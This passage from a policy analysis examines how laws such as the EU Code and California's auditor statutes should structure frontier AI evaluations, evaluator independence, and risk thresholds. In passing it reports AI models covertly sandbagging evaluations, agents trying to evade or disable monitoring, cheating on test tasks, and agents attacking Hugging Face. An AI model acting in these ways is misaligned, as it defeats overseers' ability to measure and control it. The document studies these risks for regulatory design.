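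Several methods can be at the forefront at once and give very different results, as the two harnesses did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A developer testing for a dangerous ability could defend using whichever method gave the lower score.

The best available method may also be poor. OpenAI has concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model covertly underperformed, or "sandbagged". A developer that used the most advanced checks for sandbagging would meet the standard, but the regulator still wouldn't know whether the results reflected the model's full capabilities. The Code reduces this problem by requiring a safety margin to account for under-elicitation, but it doesn't say how large the margin should be.

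The Code's recital on interpretation is meant to help with such disputes. Citing the speed of AI development, it calls for "purposive interpretation", which means reading a rule in light of its purpose. An official could use it against a developer that ran an excellent test on a version of the model nobody would ever use. The recital helps much less when two serious methods disagree, because both serve the purpose of assessing systemic risk. A developer can also appeal to purpose. Another recital says that a more efficient method with equal or better safety outcomes deserves recognition as an advance in the state of the art, and a developer could cite this to defend a cheaper test.

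European car law shows how such an argument can go. Besides the laboratory test, EU rules required emission controls to work "in normal use" and banned defeat devices, with exceptions such as devices needed to protect the engine from damage. After the scandal, Volkswagen gave affected cars new software that kept emissions within the limits only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this software was also a defeat device, because colder weather is normal in much of the Union. The purposive reading won, but the ruling came almost seven years after the scandal began, and an AI developer may replace its leading model several times in one year.

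Drafters can shorten such disputes by adding fixed minimums to a general standard. The Code does this in places. For example, it suggests three years of relevant work experience as one qualification for an evaluator. It is more precise about security, where the glossary describes the outside attackers a developer must protect its model against as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The appendix on elicitation has no such figure for the "misuse actors" whom testers must match. Adding one would stop a developer from choosing an amateur as the attacker in its cyber test, while leaving the choice of test open.

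### Plans that developers write themselves

California's SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the developer's published framework, which makes the developer's promises easy to enforce. If a framework says that the developer will test every new model on 50 recent software flaws, and the records show 20, an official can find a violation by comparing the two numbers, without assessing cyber risk. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

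Coglianese and Lazer argue that such rules make most sense when the harm is hard to measure and the companies differ widely or their technology changes quickly. Frontier AI fits this description well. Catastrophes are too rare to count, developers know more about their models than any official does, and the technology changes within months. Companies may also follow rules more willingly if they wrote them, and they can try better methods without asking permission.

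However, a company has an incentive to plan for the problems that are cheap to fix. Coglianese and Lazer give an example. Suppose a study of a factory's processes has a 10 per cent chance of finding a change that saves the company $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the study is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If the study also has a 10 per cent chance of finding a hazard that the regulator will force the company to fix for $2 million, the company should expect to lose $100,000 on top of the cost of the study, so it is better off not doing the study. An AI developer is in the same position if its framework requires it to delay a model's release when there is evidence of sabotage by the model, because it can avoid the delay by not studying sabotage very hard.

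US food safety rules show how required plans work in practice. Since the late 1990s, meat and poultry plants have had to analyse the hazards at every stage of production, choose points where they can control them, set limits, and keep records. The US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44, of which 42 had incomplete hazard analyses. The department had inspectors at every plant, but they could judge only whether the plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said that reviewing all the plans could take up to five more years.

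But the prevalence of Salmonella fell by about 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that this before-and-after comparison doesn't rule out other causes. It is still some evidence that a badly designed plan can be better than none, perhaps because the paperwork makes managers pay attention. Laboratory tests can also measure contamination, so officials could see that it was falling. California has no similar way to measure whether the risk of an AI catastrophe has gone down.

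The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess their own systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to children, at least once a year, and Article 37 makes them pay for an annual independent audit. The auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The Act leaves many of its terms vague, and in some of the first audits, which platforms published in November 2024, the auditor used definitions and benchmarks that the platform itself had supplied. A positive opinion could therefore mean that the platform had carried out the process it described, rather than that it had found its most serious risks.

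Under the Act, an auditor whose opinion isn't positive must recommend improvements, and the platform has one month to set out how it will make them or explain why it won't. This process can correct only the faults the auditor notices, and an auditor who uses the platform's own benchmark is unlikely to notice that the benchmark is too low.

Regulators could also approve plans before companies rely on them. Canada does this for fish processors, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks plans only at inspections, apparently because it has too few staff for the number of plants. Coglianese and Lazer think early involvement is more useful when it is hard to say in advance what a good plan contains, as it is with AI. Early involvement is also more feasible for AI, because few companies develop frontier models. Under the Code, signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office within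 five business days of confirming them, but they don't need its approval.

Even with better supervision, plans may be a weak basis for regulation. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that this approach deserves more attention but is unlikely to produce results reliable enough to be the main way of protecting the environment.

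### The case for named tests

One benefit of naming a test in law is that regulators can compare results. If every developer tests its model on the same 50 flaws with the same computing budget, a regulator can tell which model is most capable and how fast the whole field is improving. Under a general standard or a set of private plans, one company may report the best of 50 attempts and another the best of 10. A legislature would lose this comparability if it responded to the bad outcomes in the Volkswagen and OFHEO cases by never naming a test.

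A named test also gives developers legal certainty, because they know in advance what they have to do and roughly what it will cost. This matters under the AI Act, because the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It seems unfair to punish a company for not using the most advanced method when nobody had identified that method beforehand. Following the Code doesn't remove the uncertainty, since the Code says adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Small developers benefit most from a named test, because they may have no staff who can judge which of twenty methods is the most advanced.

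These are good reasons to name a test, but not to rely on it alone. Predictability lets an honest developer budget for a test, but it also lets another developer adapt its model to it. Scores can be comparable across the whole field even if they no longer mean anything. A regulator can also keep the tasks secret without losing comparability, by publishing the format, the scoring and the computing budget. That would have been difficult under OFHEO's law, which required a test that anyone could reproduce.

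### Combining the three

Some regulators already combine the forms. The Department of Agriculture added limits on Salmonella and E. coli to its planning rule, so a plant with a well-written plan could still fail a laboratory test. But in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the Salmonella limit exceeded the department's powers, because it partly measured contamination that was already on the meat when it reached the plant. A legislature that wants a named AI test added to a developer's plan should therefore give the regulator clear authority to require it, and make sure the result depends on things the developer controls. Whether a developer met a limit on the number of cyberattacks in a year, for example, would depend mostly on other people.

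The FDA uses a different combination for seafood, a general binding rule with a detailed guide to control measures that the agency would probably accept. A company may use other measures if it shows scientifically that they provide equivalent safety. This approach would suit AI evaluations well. The AI Office could list a few acceptable cyber tests each year, and a developer that preferred its own would have to show that it was at least as informative. This would give small companies certainty and still let large ones innovate. Coglianese and Lazer mention the main danger, that companies come to treat such guides as binding. For AI, that would bring back the ageing problem unless every list had an expiry date.

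The cyberattack law could use all three forms:

1. Every developer runs a common test, with fixed scoring and computing limits, on recent flaws that the regulator replaces each year.
2. The developer also runs a state-of-the-art evaluation of its own, with at least the resources of an attacker whom the rule describes in numbers.
3. Before either test, the developer files a plan that says which results would delay release, and the regulator can reject the plan as too weak.

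The common test lets the regulator compare models. The second duty covers abilities that the common test misses, and makes it less useful to adapt a model to that test. The third duty puts a plan on file, so the developer can't wait to see a bad result before deciding what it means. The Code has the second duty and much of the third, but no common test. SB 53 has only the third, and the state can't reject a plan for being weak.

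The combination costs more, but the common test probably adds little if, like CyberGym, it costs a few thousand dollars to run. Most of the extra cost would come from the developer's own evaluation, which signatories to the Code already have to carry out. The regulator has the harder job. Its staff have to replace the flaws every year, recognise a weak plan and judge whether an unfamiliar method is state of the art. The meat inspectors were present every day but still couldn't tell whether a hazard analysis was any good, because most lacked the training in microbiology.

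## Who runs the test and what they can see

A legislature could adopt all three parts of the cyberattack law and still get misleading results, because the testers may want the model to pass or may not see enough of it to notice a problem. Testers can work for the developer or the regulator, or be outsiders. The developer can choose and pay an outside evaluator, or an authority can assign one and pay it from a common fund.

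| Who runs the test | What the regulator gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | Close knowledge of the model, full access, tests from early in training | Distance, because the testers' employer profits from a pass |
| An outside evaluator the developer pays | Specialist skills and methods the developer may lack | Time and candour, because the developer sets the terms and can hire someone else next time |
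| An evaluator assigned by an authority or paid from a common fund | Findings from someone who has less need to please the developer | Familiarity with the model, and sometimes the best specialist |
| The regulator's own staff | Legal power to demand access, no client to lose | Speed and expertise, because the state competes with the companies for staff |

In-house testers can find a weakness during training, while the developer can still change the model, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* explains. They also have material that outsiders lack, such as the recorded and simulated incidents OpenAI has used to test its monitoring systems, including some in which AI agents tried to evade or disable those systems. But in-house testers who report that a model is dangerous may delay their employer's biggest release of the year.

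Outside evaluators don't work for the developer, but they usually depend on it for time and access. NPR reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing Astra before release, but SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Kokotajlo thinks the work is rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

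An evaluator can depend on a developer even if it charges no fee. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of tokens to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and that OpenAI paid for the credits. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

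A developer that chooses its evaluator can also shop for a good result. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could effectively shop for the rating they wanted (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). This can happen even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators each run the demanding test from the earlier example, and their errors are independent. Each would clear 10 of 100 dangerous models, but a developer that commissioned all five would get at least one clean report for about 41 of the 100, and could publish only that report. Requiring developers to disclose every evaluation they commission would prevent this at little expense.

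Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested the idea, modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates US securities firms and is funded by them. Such a body would reduce any one developer's influence over its evaluator. But if the developers also governed it, they would share an interest in tests that most of their models pass.

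### The environmental auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from a randomised experiment at factories in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. The state already required heavily polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

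The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system that ran for two years, while the rest kept the old one. The new system made these changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
3. Independent technicians measured a random 20 per cent of the readings again.
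4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the technicians.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, while the technicians found that 59 per cent did. This implies that more than half of the auditors' reports of compliance were wrong. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading complied.

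The plants' average emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the plants that had polluted most. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new rules. This suggests that the firms already knew how to measure pollution, and that the old system gave them a reason not to report it.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or re-checks. The plants also had a reason to respond, because Gujarat's pollution regulator could order a plant to close.

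Adding inspections by the regulator's own staff had less effect. In another Gujarat experiment, published in 2018, the same economists doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and assigned the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The economists think the extra inspections were poorly targeted, because the regulator had found more of the extreme polluters when it chose which plants to inspect. A regulator with a small AI testing team may therefore do better to send it where there are warning signs than to spread it evenly.

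### How far the result applies to AI

Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random across hundreds of plants, but only a few organisations can test a frontier model for any given risk, and they specialise. SecureBio tests for biological risks and Apollo for deception, so randomly assigning Apollo to a biology test would be pointless. If there were three qualified candidates for each risk, random assignment could still stop a developer from picking the most lenient one, but all three would know they would soon work with the same developer again.

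An AI evaluation is also much harder to re-check than a pollution reading. A second technician can put a similar instrument into the same chimney, and a large difference between the two readings suggests that someone misreported. METR got estimates ranging from 11.3 to over 270 hours from one set of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating. If one evaluator reported 11.3 hours and a second got 71, the difference wouldn't show that the first was dishonest.

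An authority could still re-check parts of the work. It could rerun a sample of tasks with the same code and settings, or read the transcripts to see whether the model refused or the software crashed. It could also secretly include a reference model that researchers had trained to have a dangerous trait, and pay the evaluators more if they found it. The extra pay would resemble the second-year payments in Gujarat. However, skill at finding planted traits may not carry over to traits that arise by accident.

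Re-checks wouldn't catch an evaluator who avoids the harshest test to get invited back, because every number in the report could be correct. This seems to be the more likely problem in AI. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember who wrote one of the state's new auditing laws, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." An authority would therefore have to review the evaluator's choice of tests as well as the results.

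Even if a central fund pays the evaluator, the developer still controls the model. The evaluator may need an unreleased version, another one that doesn't refuse requests, and a lot of computing power. If the fund covers only salaries, the evaluator will still depend on the developer for everything else. So the fund should also pay for computing, and the law should guarantee access to the model versions the evaluator needs.

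Despite these differences, the study is a strong reason to distrust a system in which developers choose and pay their evaluators. Pollution auditors reported false figures even though another technician could easily have exposed them. An AI evaluator has more room for judgement and less risk of exposure, so its incentives probably matter at least as much.

### What the Code gives evaluators

Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's Code applies to the developer's own evaluation team, and Appendix 3.5 extends most of it to outsiders. Teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code lists several signs of this expertise, including a relevant doctorate or recognised publications, the design of a widely used evaluation method, and three years' work in the field. Any one of these is enough, as is equivalent experience, so a self-taught hacker with a good record could qualify.

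The appendix then lists what the team must get:

| Resource | What it includes | Why it matters in a cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Where appropriate, the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards | In the public version, a refusal can hide the ability to write an exploit |
| Information | The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data, past results | The model may have seen the test's flaws during training |
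| Time | At least 20 business days, as an example that suits most risks and methods | The team has to adapt the test, run it and investigate odd failures |
| Other resources | Adequate computing, staff and engineering support | Engineers can find bugs that make the model look weaker than it is |

SecureBio had four days with Astra, a fifth of the 20 days mentioned in the Code. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the Code, because the 20 days are only an example and other evaluators may have had longer. But an official could ask OpenAI, which signed the Code in 2025, why four days were enough for a biology evaluation of its most capable model.

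Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must have both their own staff and independent external evaluators test the model. The AI Act itself doesn't require this. The external evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. These qualifications don't cover financial ties, so an official who objects to an evaluator's business ties would have to rely on the word "independent". The developer also chooses the evaluators, as plants chose their auditors under Gujarat's old system.

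The developer may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of an outside test without the evaluator's permission. Otherwise, if a secret cyber test contained 50 software flaws, the developer could collect them and train its next model on them.

A developer can skip external testing if its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must have searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. If the search and the test each take 20 business days, together they take eight weeks, so starting the search two weeks before release is too late. The developer must also allow for the extra uncertainty of releasing without an external test when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

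The exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, since a strict rule would let a shortage of biologists block every release. But a developer could also create the shortage by offering poor terms. If it offered four days and no access to the version of the model without refusals, good evaluators might decline, and the developer could then report that it had found nobody. Before accepting the exception, an official should see the terms the developer offered as well as the advertisement.

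### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission can test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, rather than rely on evaluators that the developer appoints. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out how. Article 2 ties access to the objectives of the evaluation, so how much access the Commission can get depends partly on which of the two purposes in Article 92(1) of the AI Act it is pursuing. An official checking whether a developer ran its promised tests may need only records and a few repeat runs, but one investigating whether thieves could retrain a stolen model to remove its refusals has good reason to ask for the weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's behaviour.

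Under Article 2, the Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, source code, the computers that run the model, and tools to inspect and change the model's state while it works. The Commission can also ask for everything the developer's own employees can use. The developer must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation.

The Commission can even specify how fast the service must run. This matters because a developer could grant access to the right model and still make the test impractical by limiting how fast the model runs. If an evaluator gives a model 50 attempts at each of 50 flaws, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the full test could use 6.25 billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, it would take almost two years. With 100 copies of the model running at once, it would take about a week.

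Under Article 2(3), the Commission may require the developer to switch off logging that could record what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This goes further than the Code's rule on test data. With the logs off, the developer can't learn which dangerous abilities interest the Commission or prepare its answers before the Commission has finished.

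When choosing experts, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider of AI models or systems. It must also consider any contracts they have had with the developer concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. These contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert. If they did, the Commission would probably lose most of the organisations that have tested frontier models before release. It could choose university researchers without such ties, but they may never have worked with an unreleased model. The regulation lets the Commission keep a standing list of experts or appoint members of the Act's scientific panel directly, so it doesn't have to start a new search for each case. Developers can object to an expert's independence or qualifications, but they don't choose the replacement.

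The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. In urgent cases, it can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. These powers are much stronger than any private evaluator's. They have been available only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use them against a company that resists, or whether it has enough experts to use the access it can demand.

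### California: auditing controls and testing models

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to have an audit. AB 1405 sets rules for anyone who sells a "covered AI audit", which a law firm's briefing on Mondaq describes as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the Governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), these organisations review the models themselves for safety risks.

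An audit of controls and a test of the model can give opposite results. Suppose the developer in the cyberattack example requires staff to test each model on 50 recent flaws and two managers to sign the result, and delays release if the model exploits 20 or more. An auditor reads the records and finds that staff ran the test, the model exploited 12 flaws, and both managers signed, so the controls worked. An evaluator then runs the same model with better tools, and it exploits 24, enough to delay release. The auditor was right about the controls but was not asked to find out what the model can do.

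An audit can also find problems that a test of the current model can't, such as managers having signed the last three results without reading them. A company like that might handle this model safely by luck and mishandle the next one. A regulator therefore needs both an audit and a test, but Illinois will require only the audit.

AB 1405's independence rules are fairly strict. From 2029, only registered auditors may perform covered audits. They may not have any interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, assess their own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Licensed accountants in good standing count as meeting some of these requirements, which makes sense for an audit of signatures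 and records but not for a test of whether a model is hiding its ability.

The rules still let a company choose and pay its auditor. SB 813 gives the company a reason to want a favourable report, because an audit under the statute is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm the company's model caused. The briefing suggests courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor. Auditing organisations must report any funding sources that bear on their independence, which would help a court decide how much weight to give their work. The governor's order brought several deadlines forward by about a year, and the state now has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for designating these organisations.

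### The November report

The same order asked experts to recommend stronger rules, and the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November. The California Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from the state's emergency office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. It recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set the basic safety standards, and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, get sufficient access to the models and send regulators unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

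This would change current law considerably by making independent testing of the model compulsory. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or expertise. According to CalMatters, the report also recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, which would adopt one element of the Gujarat reform. But companies would apparently still pay the auditors, since the report recommends a surcharge on audit fees to fund a public computing service. A surcharge would add more to the price of a thorough audit than a superficial one, so a levy on developers' revenue would be better.

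Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess themselves only to satisfy a law. That can make it harder for assessors to win support inside a company for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies that test voluntarily to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both could be right, because a legal duty can make careless companies do more while leading careful ones to do only what the law requires, though the effect on careless companies matters more for catastrophic risks.

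The recommendations aren't binding. In late November, Governor Gavin Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*).

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the company. These evaluators could follow a model through training instead of first seeing it a few days before release. Anthropic announced the first partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, and promised Accenture's evaluators employee-like access. But Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so an Accenture team that reported a serious danger in Claude could hurt its own firm's sales.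 NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict.

OpenAI chose four AI research organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

| Organisation | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models, some unreleased, could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
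| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own alignment evaluations after training |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to help find and fix faults |

These projects mainly concern whether the models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. As ITPro describes them, none measures how much a model could help a hacker or someone making a biological weapon. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish its findings. Its work may make the models safer, but if it later judged a model it had helped repair, it would be assessing its own work.

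The access is also narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would probably deter an engineer who wanted to describe an ignored test result. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

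More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for a higher standard. They want companies to give several groups the same access as internal safety staff, and to choose evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Using several groups would also make each one easier to check. California's November report proposes protecting AI whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees, which might help an engineer, or perhaps an embedded evaluator, report a concern without the company's approval.

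### Security and trade secrets

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Anyone who can copy a model's weights can also leak them, and whoever obtains them could then remove the model's safeguards. The Code therefore directs signatories to take security measures when they give evaluators more access.

The added risk of the weights being leaked or stolen depends on where evaluators use them. If 500 employees already have access and five evaluators join them on the same computers, the risk rises by only 1 per cent, assuming everyone is equally likely to leak. If the evaluators instead copy the weights to their own office, thieves have a second place to attack, perhaps with weaker security. Working on the developer's machines is therefore usually safer.

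That arrangement makes it easier for the developer to watch the test, so the Commission may need to have the logs switched off. But without logs, the developer might not notice someone stealing the model through an evaluator's account. The Commission could reduce this risk by keeping its own sealed record, which investigators would open only if they suspected theft.

Trade secrets are also a problem, because the same few evaluators work for competing companies. An employee who learns how one developer's training method works may find it hard to forget when evaluating a competitor's model. Confidentiality agreements help, and an evaluator could assign separate teams to rival clients, though a small nonprofit may not have enough staff.

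These are good reasons to keep some findings from competitors and the public, but weak reasons to keep them from a regulator. EU law already protects business secrets that a developer gives to the Commission, and experts who work for the Commission must keep them confidential. A company has a stronger case for not opening all its internal messages, which contain personal matters, legal advice and product plans as well as safety discussions. OpenAI could address much of this concern by opening only the channels where staff discuss the model under evaluation.

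## How results become decisions

Even evaluators with full access and no stake in the outcome produce only scores, and someone has to decide what to do about them. When a developer reports "14 of 50 flaws exploited" and then releases its model, there are several steps between the score and the release, and any of them can be wrong even if the score is correct.

| Step | In the cyberattack example | How it can go wrong |
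|---|---|---|
| From score to capability | The model exploited 14 of 50 flaws, so it can exploit about 28 per cent of recent flaws of this kind | With better tools it would have exploited 20 |
| From capability to risk | A gang would usually fail with any one flaw | The gang can try many flaws and needs only one |
| Comparison with a threshold | 14 is below 20, the score at which the developer restricts access | Nobody has shown that 19 is safe |
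| Safety margin | The developer allows for what the test missed and for later improvement | The allowance is a guess |
| Action | The developer releases the model | Managers would have released it at any score |

### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold of 20 flaws has so far been arbitrary, but a developer can derive a better one from the risk it is willing to accept. Suppose a hospital's record system relies on five open-source programs, and each contains one unreported flaw. If a model can exploit 28 per cent of such flaws, and its chances with each are independent, it has an 81 per cent chance of getting in. At the threshold of 20 flaws, or 40 per cent, that chance rises to 92 per cent. To keep it below 25 per cent, the developer would have to restrict access once the model exploited three of the 50 flaws. A threshold of 20 might still be right if the developer can show that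 the hospital's monitoring stops most intruders.

Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's Code requires this kind of reasoning. For each of the Code's four main risks, a signatory has to define measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on what a model can do, and may also take into account the model's propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The signatory also has to justify its view that using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. Under Measure 1.1, it describes in advance which safeguards each tier would require and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

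The developer sets the tiers, and the Code doesn't specify how many exploited flaws are too many, so two companies could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about identical models.

A company can also move its own threshold. In Anthropic's safety policy, the CB-2 threshold concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic changed the description of CB-2 in May 2026. It had covered models that significantly help threat actors, and now covers only those that can replace scarce, world-leading experts. Mowshowitz calls the new threshold strictly harder to reach. He also objects that Anthropic describes the change as a clarification in its system card but as a revision in the policy itself.

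The following month, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card reported that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not cross the CB-2 threshold. Under the old description, as Mowshowitz gives it, the same finding might have counted as crossing it. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since "significantly help" is vague. But a regulator that read only "below CB-2" in two successive reports wouldn't know that the threshold had changed. The Code partly prevents this by requiring signatories to attach a changelog to every new version of their framework, explaining what they changed and why.

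### How large a margin

Measure 4.1 also requires the developer to leave a safety margin when comparing a result with a tier. The margin has to account for later improvements in the model, weaknesses in the assessment such as under-elicitation, and the possibility that someone gets around the safeguards.

In the cyberattack example, the developer might estimate that better elicitation would add 4 flaws to the score of 14, and that tools released over the next six months would add 5. The total is 23, so the developer should restrict access even though the measured score is below 20. With this margin of 9, it should restrict access at any measured score of 11 or more.

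Chance adds further uncertainty. If the 50 flaws are a random sample of recent ones, a score of 14 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9 to 21 in 50. The same success rate on 500 flaws would narrow this range to roughly 12 to 16 in 50. A developer that runs a small test therefore needs a larger margin, which gives it a reason to test on more flaws.

The best guide to the size of the margin is probably the past accuracy of similar assessments, which the Code mentions. If outsiders got a developer's last three models to exploit 3, 6 and 4 more flaws after release than the developer had before release, an allowance of 1 for the next model is too small.

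Under Measure 4.2, signatories may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or are expected to become so soon, the signatory has to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the analysis. Reaching a tier therefore doesn't always prevent release. A model that exploits 23 flaws can still be released if the developer adds safeguards and then finds the remaining risk acceptable. The decision then depends mainly on how well the developer tested the safeguards.

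### Stating the assumptions

A developer can define tiers and add a margin but still rely on assumptions that nobody has examined. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that the law should make developers list these assumptions and defend them. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. They discuss three assumptions about existing models and seven about future ones, of which these are the main ones:

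| Assumption | What it would mean under the cyberattack law |
|---|---|
| The evaluators have considered every route to harm | Attackers have no important way into a hospital that the developer has overlooked |
| The test is a valid stand-in for the harm | A model that can't exploit the 50 flaws can't help a gang break in |
| The evaluators brought out the model's full ability | No gang could get much more out of the model |
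| Warning signs come before the danger | Models learn to exploit single flaws before they can run a whole attack |
| The gap is long enough to notice | The developer tests often enough to catch a model between those two stages |
| Forecasts are accurate | The developer can predict how its next model will score |

We can check the second assumption against the example. Barnett and Thiergart count a test as a valid stand-in only if a model has to succeed at it in order to do the harm. The test of 50 flaws doesn't meet this condition, because a gang could instead have the model pose as the IT department and write to a hospital clerk asking for a password. A model that exploited none of the 50 flaws might be very good at this.

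The developer could respond by limiting its claim to attacks that begin with an unknown software flaw. The test would then be a reasonable stand-in, but the first assumption would fail because the developer would have left out a route it knows about. A regulator that saw only "0 of 50" might not notice the omission. With the assumption written down, the regulator can see that the developer also needs to test how well the model deceives hospital staff.

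Under the proposal, outside experts would review the developer's list and its justifications. The law could then stop development and some uses if an evaluation showed that a system was too likely to be dangerous, or if the developer failed to justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart want the assumptions to hold "with very high probability".

Under a law that followed the proposal strictly, this second ground for stopping would halt most frontier development at once, whatever the tests found. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers with enough expertise may be able to justify some of the assumptions when the risk is misuse by people. When the risk is AI systems acting on their own, they see no clear way to justify assumptions such as full elicitation. OpenAI's admission that it probably couldn't catch Astra underperforming on purpose suggests that this is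 still true. Someone who believes the risk of catastrophe is high may want a halt, but a legislature should adopt one openly rather than through a rule about paperwork. It could also adopt only the list and the review, which would be useful even if an unjustified assumption led to restricted access instead of a halt.

### What a regulator needs to see

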